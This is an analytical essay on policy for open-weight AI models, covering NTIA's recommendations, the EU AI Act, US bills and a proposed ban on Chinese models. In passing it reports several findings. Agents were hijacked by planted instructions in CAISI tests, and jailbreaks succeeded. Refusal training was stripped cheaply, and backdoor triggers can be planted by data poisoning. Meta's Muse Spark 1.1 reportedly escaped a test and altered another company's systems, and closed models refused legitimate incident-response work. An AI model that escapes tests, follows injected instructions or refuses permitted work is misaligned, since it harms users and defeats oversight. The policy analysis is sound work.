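In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report the President had ordered. The report compared restricting weights, monitoring the risks and promoting openness, and recommended monitoring. NTIA thought the evidence of marginal risk was too weak either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently.

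NTIA proposed that the government first collect evidence, partly by requiring audits of some closed models, because their abilities indicate what open-weight models will be able to do later. The government would then compare the evidence with thresholds for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold, the government would consider acting on the weights or elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous materials.

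NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any restriction on access to models. The marginal risks also had to "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefits. This test is stricter than the decision rule, which only requires the risks to outweigh the benefits by any amount. If "substantially outweigh" means the risks must be twice the benefits, the 2% threshold in the earlier example becomes 4%.

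An appendix illustrates the plan with a weapon that someone might build with a model's help. The government's response depends on how much education the builder needs and how hard the materials are to buy. If the builder needs a specialised doctorate and the materials come from heavily regulated suppliers, the government does nothing. If a specialised master's degree is enough and suppliers face no legal restrictions, the government considers restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could build the weapon and the materials are already heavily regulated, restricting models is the only option left.

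NTIA presented this grid as an example of how to decide, not as a set of real thresholds. The grid doesn't account for whether an earlier open-weight model would give the builder the same help, so a government that applied it literally might restrict a new release that added almost nothing to the danger.

The plan also depends on having enough time. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the frontier lag, because a restriction works best before a capability appears in any open-weight model. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes 2024 estimates of the lag ranging from about six months to a year and a half. By July 2026, AISI put it at four to seven months for hacking, which leaves less time to collect evidence, evaluate it and act.

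NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. President Trump revoked the order that called for the report in January 2025, but CAISI now does some of the testing that NTIA wanted. However, its assessment of GLM-5.2 came too late to support a delay.

### The European Union's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its rules for general-purpose AI. Developers normally have to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence doesn't have to do either, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

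The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model does so if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. These obligations took effect in August 2025.

Of the possible restrictions, the EU has chosen reporting and testing for the largest open models. The AI Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall does little once people have downloaded the weights, so the Commission would have to act before release for this power to have its full effect.

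The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger. NTIA noted that Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights did better on several tests than a Llama 2 model with 70 billion. Many of the image generators that people use to make sexual abuse images are smaller still. Casper and colleagues defend computing thresholds for process rules, because the worst result of a mistake is some unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake in a ban would be much more serious, and the EU mostly avoids it by using the threshold to decide which models need testing.

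### The American review and the bills in Congress

As of August 2026, the US government's voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese models. He thinks they were right to oppose a ban, but that this doesn't justify exempting open models from review. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it makes no sense to test that version less rigorously because its weights will be public.

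Open models are worth reviewing even though users can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy answers the objection that this makes review pointless by arguing that people can also remove safeguards from closed models. A better answer is that reviewers can test what an open model does without its safeguards. Testing is one of the least burdensome steps on the ladder. It is most useful for open weights because the developer can't correct a mistake after release, so reviews should prioritize open models rather than exclude them.

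By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
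| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a plan for uniform national rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described its audits, incident reports and requirements that varied with developer size. The revised bill, like the other two proposals, would let states keep stronger laws.

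The MONITOR Act would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Harmless models would have to wait too, so the requirement would be worthwhile only if the review was quick or dangerous models were common. If an open-weight model failed the review, its developer would have to change the model itself in a way that users couldn't easily reverse, rather than just add filters.

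The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. This would give the developer of a closed model a reason to monitor and correct it. If the same liability covered every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, it could deter publication as effectively as a ban, without the government having to produce evidence that the model was dangerous.

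*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also calls for emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That condition suits a closed model that is attacking computers now. With open weights, the government's best chance to act is before release, but the harm may come months later, after someone has fine-tuned the model. Officials might therefore have to show immediate danger while the danger was still distant. The Commerce Secretary's separate power to block unacceptably dangerous releases would fit open weights better.

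Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, raises the same difficulty. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a launch that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to be imminent.

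The figures of 50 people and $1 billion describe the size of the harm, but a standard of proof also has to specify how likely the harm must be. Blocking a model could cost more than it saves if the harm is near the lower limit. For example, if blocking costs $2 billion, it isn't worth doing to prevent $1 billion in damage, even if the damage is certain.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and suspects that Anthropic put its business interests first. A high bar for blocking releases would protect Anthropic's models. If it applied equally to open-weight models, it would also protect Anthropic's rivals, which doesn't fit the accusation that Anthropic wants the law to shut them out.

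Timing may matter more than any of these differences. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but that most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed models at hacking by four to seven months, they will match the best closed models of December 2026 about a year before those measures begin.

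## A worked case: the proposed ban on Chinese open-weight models

Officials and lawmakers in Washington have discussed several bans on Chinese open-weight models. The broadest would stop American companies from using the models at all. A narrower one would keep them out of federal systems and federal contract work, and another would keep them out of sensitive jobs in critical infrastructure, such as running a power grid.

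### The proposals and where they stand

The proposed contractor ban predates Kimi K3. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*. The committee had concluded that DeepSeek was collecting Americans' data and sending it to China. Two months later, members of both parties proposed a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, was among the witnesses who testified to the committee about the AI race with China.

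Officials also considered using the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms can't supply without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) described listing as a way to block American access to a company's technology. Listing probably wouldn't block access to open weights, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, and downloading a model doesn't send the company anything. Americans still download Z.AI's models, although the company has been on the list since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu.

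The reports of 20 July 2026 revived the idea of a general ban. Officials were weighing procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without forbidding it. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban on downloadable weights would be nearly impossible to enforce. By mid-October, the government had neither imposed a general ban nor put more Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

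On 20 November, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They had obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk infrastructure functions, with a narrow waiver process for government work. These restrictions would still allow Airbnb to use a Chinese model to answer its guests.

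Committee chairs can recommend a rule but not impose one. Some departments already ban Chinese models, but in July Slashdot noted that American companies were free to use them. In early December, the wider contractor ban was still only a recommendation.

The chairs' case combines several claims that need different evidence. War on the Rocks similarly distinguishes between sabotage of the software supply chain, spying, help to malicious actors and economic damage, and recommends a targeted remedy for each.

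### Hidden behaviour and flawed code

The claim that Chinese models harm their users covers both sabotage and poor training. A model might write insecure code for an American bank because it contains a secret trigger that makes it do so, or because its developer trained it badly. Both would harm the bank, but only sabotage would show that the developer had hostile intentions.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, published in September 2025, is the best-known test. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three of them closed. CAISI built agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, R1-0528 complied with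 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes open models modified to stop them refusing requests, objected that CAISI had found no back door, spyware or secret transmission of data. He accused CAISI of presenting ordinary weaknesses of open models as a national security threat. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI, so both sides had something to gain.

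Hartford was right that the evaluation did not show sabotage, but the weakness it found still matters to users. An assistant that obeys a stranger's email can leak passwords even if nobody sabotaged it. The result applies only to one model from May 2025. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026 and found that it probably resisted such takeovers better than other open-weight models, so a model's nationality is a poor substitute for testing it.

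In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published its tests of code written by DeepSeek's R1. The code had severe flaws 19% of the time when the requests were ordinary, and 27.2% of the time when they mentioned that it was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a politically sensitive subject in China. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the difference. It suggested that the difference might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line, and did not claim that DeepSeek had planned it.

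The chairs cite research of this kind, but it suggests only a small added danger for most American companies. If 1% of a company's requests mentioned a sensitive subject and had the Tibet rate, its overall rate of flawed code would be

0.99 × 19% + 0.01 × 27.2% ≈ 19.1%.

The ordinary rate of 19% is the bigger problem. To judge it, a company needs to know how often the model it would use instead makes the same mistakes.

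Neither CAISI nor CrowdStrike reported finding a deliberate trigger, but tests can miss one. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in a model. If one request in a million contained the trigger, a tester who tried 30,000 random requests would have only a 3% chance (1 − 0.999999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of setting it off. An American model could contain a trigger too, but Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, which is a reason to trust a Chinese developer less when a hidden flaw would be disastrous.

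The chairs also found that a Chinese military tender in July required DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This is weak evidence of hidden behaviour in the model, because armies also use ordinary commercial software. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted Meta's Llama, which does not suggest Meta had sabotaged it.

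Barring American users fits this claim better than it fits the others, because a contractor that doesn't run a model can't suffer from its flaws. The companies that sell American models would gain customers. Contractors might also break the rule without knowing it. For example, Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

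### Help to attackers

The evidence that Chinese open-weight models can help attackers is strong. The chairs cite Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks unaided, and CAISI rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. Anthropic benefits from warnings about a free competitor, but CAISI's rating and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment support the same conclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, the chairs also report that someone cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

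There is less evidence of actual attacks. In late September and early October, intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial companies. The chairs, relying on public reports, wrote that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That is a more serious case than LameHug, the malicious program that used Alibaba's Qwen. But people can also use DeepSeek's models through a paid service, so the use of one doesn't show that the attacker needed downloaded weights. An investigator would also need to know whether the tool would have worked as well with another model.

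Even if the weights were essential, barring Airbnb or a federal contractor from using DeepSeek would not have protected the Korean banks. The attacker could still have downloaded the model or used someone else's copy. The proposed rule doesn't require model hubs to remove anything. A separate rule for hosts and cloud companies, like the one MacCarthy discusses, might slow some attackers, but it would need its own evidence.

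A ban on lawful use might even help attackers slightly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after closed models refused some of the work. Under the ban, a contractor defending a federal network would need either a waiver or an equally useful American model that would do such work.

### Theft by distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The companies allegedly shared subscriptions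 among teams of developers and bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide the real customer's identity. The agencies also accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on output from Fable 5.

An accusation by three agencies is stronger evidence than Anthropic's word alone, though the agencies probably relied partly on American companies' records. Their account also contains an apparent mistake. The agencies say DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until late September. They also say Moonshot copied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had published for others to build on. Congress has good reason to ask for the underlying records, though these details don't clear DeepSeek or Moonshot.

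It is harder to establish how much the copying helped. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than a thousandth of the total. That small share doesn't refute the agencies, because a model can learn far more per word from a strong model's worked answers than from ordinary web pages. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with the same model trained without the copied answers, which outsiders can't easily build. Chinese companies also buy training data openly. The chairs cite a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling it to Chinese laboratories.

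Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the models to counterfeit goods, according to OODA Loop's *China's 'AI for All' Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. A ban on counterfeit goods deprives the counterfeiter of sales, but Airbnb and DoorDash told the investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so barring the two companies from using the models would take no income from those developers. The developers might lose influence, and they might also lose future fees because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

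Measures aimed at the copying itself fit better than a ban. The agencies advise American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, subtly change their replies to suspected copiers, and share information with each other. Anthropic has also stopped users from altering past conversations in ways that help them extract a model's reasoning, as Zhou describes. O'Brien reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* that copying is hard to pick out from the vast number of legitimate requests, so some honest customers might get worse answers. Sanctions would at least fall on the accused company, but officials should first show evidence against it. American developers of closed models would gain from any of these measures, and from a ban.

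### Dependence on foreign suppliers

The chairs compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing uses that leverage.

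The evidence of widespread use is good, because much of it comes from the companies themselves. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another Qwen model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading model hub, though one download can serve millions of customers or none.

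The evidence of dependence is weaker. IANS reports that DoorDash expected to need up to six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could replace most of the others almost immediately. In one respect, an open-weight model leaves a company less dependent on its supplier than a closed one does. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers or raise its price, but the developer of a closed American model can cut off its customers or charge them more.

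A company could still lose access to later versions. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing is moving towards releasing basic models freely, reviewing the most advanced ones and keeping the most sensitive ones inside China. A business that relied on regular free upgrades would then have to switch, but it could keep running its old model in the meantime.

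A ban would make companies pay to switch models now to avoid the risk of having to pay later. Suppose a company would pay $1 million to switch today or $1.5 million to switch in a hurry, and there is a 20% chance it will ever have to. Waiting costs it $300,000 on average, while a ban costs it $1 million for certain. With these invented figures, switching early is cheaper only if the chance of a forced switch is above two-thirds. The threshold would be lower for a water company, because a sudden failure could also harm the public.

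The chairs also recommend a national effort to build American open-weight models. That would reduce dependence without forcing anyone to switch, and it would benefit American developers and chip makers.

### Lost American leadership

"Leadership" can mean having the strongest models, the most popular open-weight models or the most successful businesses that use AI. In April 2026, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told Congress that, by one estimate, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. But the United States trailed in open-weight models. Its best one came tenth in the ranking the chairs used, behind six Chinese models.

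Neither comparison shows that American customers helped Chinese developers catch up. Showing that would require an estimate of how fast the developers would have progressed without those customers. A company that downloads a free model and runs it privately sends the model's developer no money or data, though it may add to the model's reputation and build useful tools for it. American companies also benefit, as Anysphere did when it built a commercial product on Moonshot's work.

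Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who expected the investigation to raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state and would probably have made this claim whether or not it was true. But a policymaker can check the claim by asking companies what the alternatives cost.

Restrictions on computing affect leadership more directly. New American rules limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (2026) reports that Z.AI's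 GLM-5.5, expected in November, might not appear until 2027.

These are forecasts, and a company that is behind schedule has a reason to blame the US government. The delays would also give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep their customers. Still, the forecasts suggest that controls on a few suppliers of chips and computing can slow a Chinese developer, while barring American companies from downloading free models probably can't.

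### Narrower measures

Officials can choose measures that fit particular claims and that someone is in a position to enforce.

| Measure | What it addresses | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the models inside a product | Unknown use of risky models | Government buyers and infrastructure regulators | Suppliers may not know or may lie |
| Testing before sensitive use, whatever the model's origin | Takeover by attackers and flawed code | The agency that buys the product | Tests can miss a secret trigger |
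| Running models on American machines cut off from the internet | Data leaving the country | The organisation that runs the machines | Flawed code stays flawed |
| Bar on Chinese models in sensitive contract work | Flaws that tests can't find | Contract officers | Excludes harmless models too |
| Limits on chips and rented computing | Faster development of Chinese models | Chip makers and cloud companies | No effect on models already released |
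| Account checks and information sharing | Distillation | American AI companies | Resellers hide their customers |

Disclosure has to come early, because a contractor can't obey a ban on models it doesn't know it is using. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product and where they came from. The list would also let an agency find affected products quickly if someone discovered a flaw in one of those models.

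The chairs accept that running Chinese models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Disconnecting the machine from the internet reduces that risk further. But if the model writes an insecure program and an engineer installs it elsewhere, the program will be just as insecure there, so the engineer still has to review the code, as they would code from an American model.

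Export controls can delay new models, but they can't remove weights that have already been released. They delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so officials shouldn't count every delayed release as a security benefit.

### The case for and against a contractor ban

Supporters of a contractor ban can argue that the government, as a customer, may be more cautious in choosing its own suppliers than a regulator may be in restricting other people's. An agency can't tell by reading a model's weights whether they contain a trigger. It has reason to worry about a developer that must assist Chinese intelligence, and a flaw in software for weapons or tax records could do great damage. Keeping a model out is also cheaper than removing it from many systems later. Since the ban would eliminate most of the risk from contractors' use of these models, the decision rule justifies it even if the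 probability of harm is fairly low.

Opponents can answer that the ban sorts models by nationality, although the known flaws aren't divided that way. It would exclude GLM-5.2, which did well against takeovers, and admit an American model that nobody had tested. Small contractors would lose cheap tools that larger ones can more easily replace. If the ban exempts American models built on Chinese weights, such as Composer 2, a trigger might survive the retraining. If it covers them, officials would have to find out what every model was built on.

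Opponents of the ban have the better argument about flaws that tests can find, because a rule that applied the same tests to every model would catch those flaws and leave the safe Chinese models available. Supporters have the better argument about secret triggers, but it justifies a ban only where a hidden flaw could do serious harm. It would justify banning a model from writing code for an air traffic system, but not from sorting public comments on a disconnected computer.

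| Claim | Strength of the evidence | Should the US bar lawful users? | Finding that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behaviour and flawed code | Good for weaknesses in some models; no deliberate trigger in the tests described here | Yes for sensitive federal and infrastructure work, otherwise no | A deliberate trigger in a released model would support a wider ban; a reliable way to detect triggers would remove the need for one |
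| Help to attackers | Strong for capability, thin for actual attacks | No | Investigations showing that attackers mainly used copies run by American companies |
| Distillation | Fairly strong that it happened, weak on how much it helped | No | Accounts showing that American users provide much of a copier's income |
| Dependence | Strong for wide use, weak for lock-in | No, except where a sudden failure would endanger the public | An audit showing that most important uses would take over a year to replace |
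| Lost leadership | Good for the American lag in open models, weak for its cause | No | Evidence that American users greatly speed up Chinese development |

A general ban on Chinese open-weight models is therefore unjustified on the present evidence. A ban limited to sensitive work is reasonable if it expires after a year unless renewed and agencies can waive it for a model they have tested and isolated. Before each renewal, CAISI should run the same tests on the Chinese models and the American ones contractors would use instead, and publish both sets of results.
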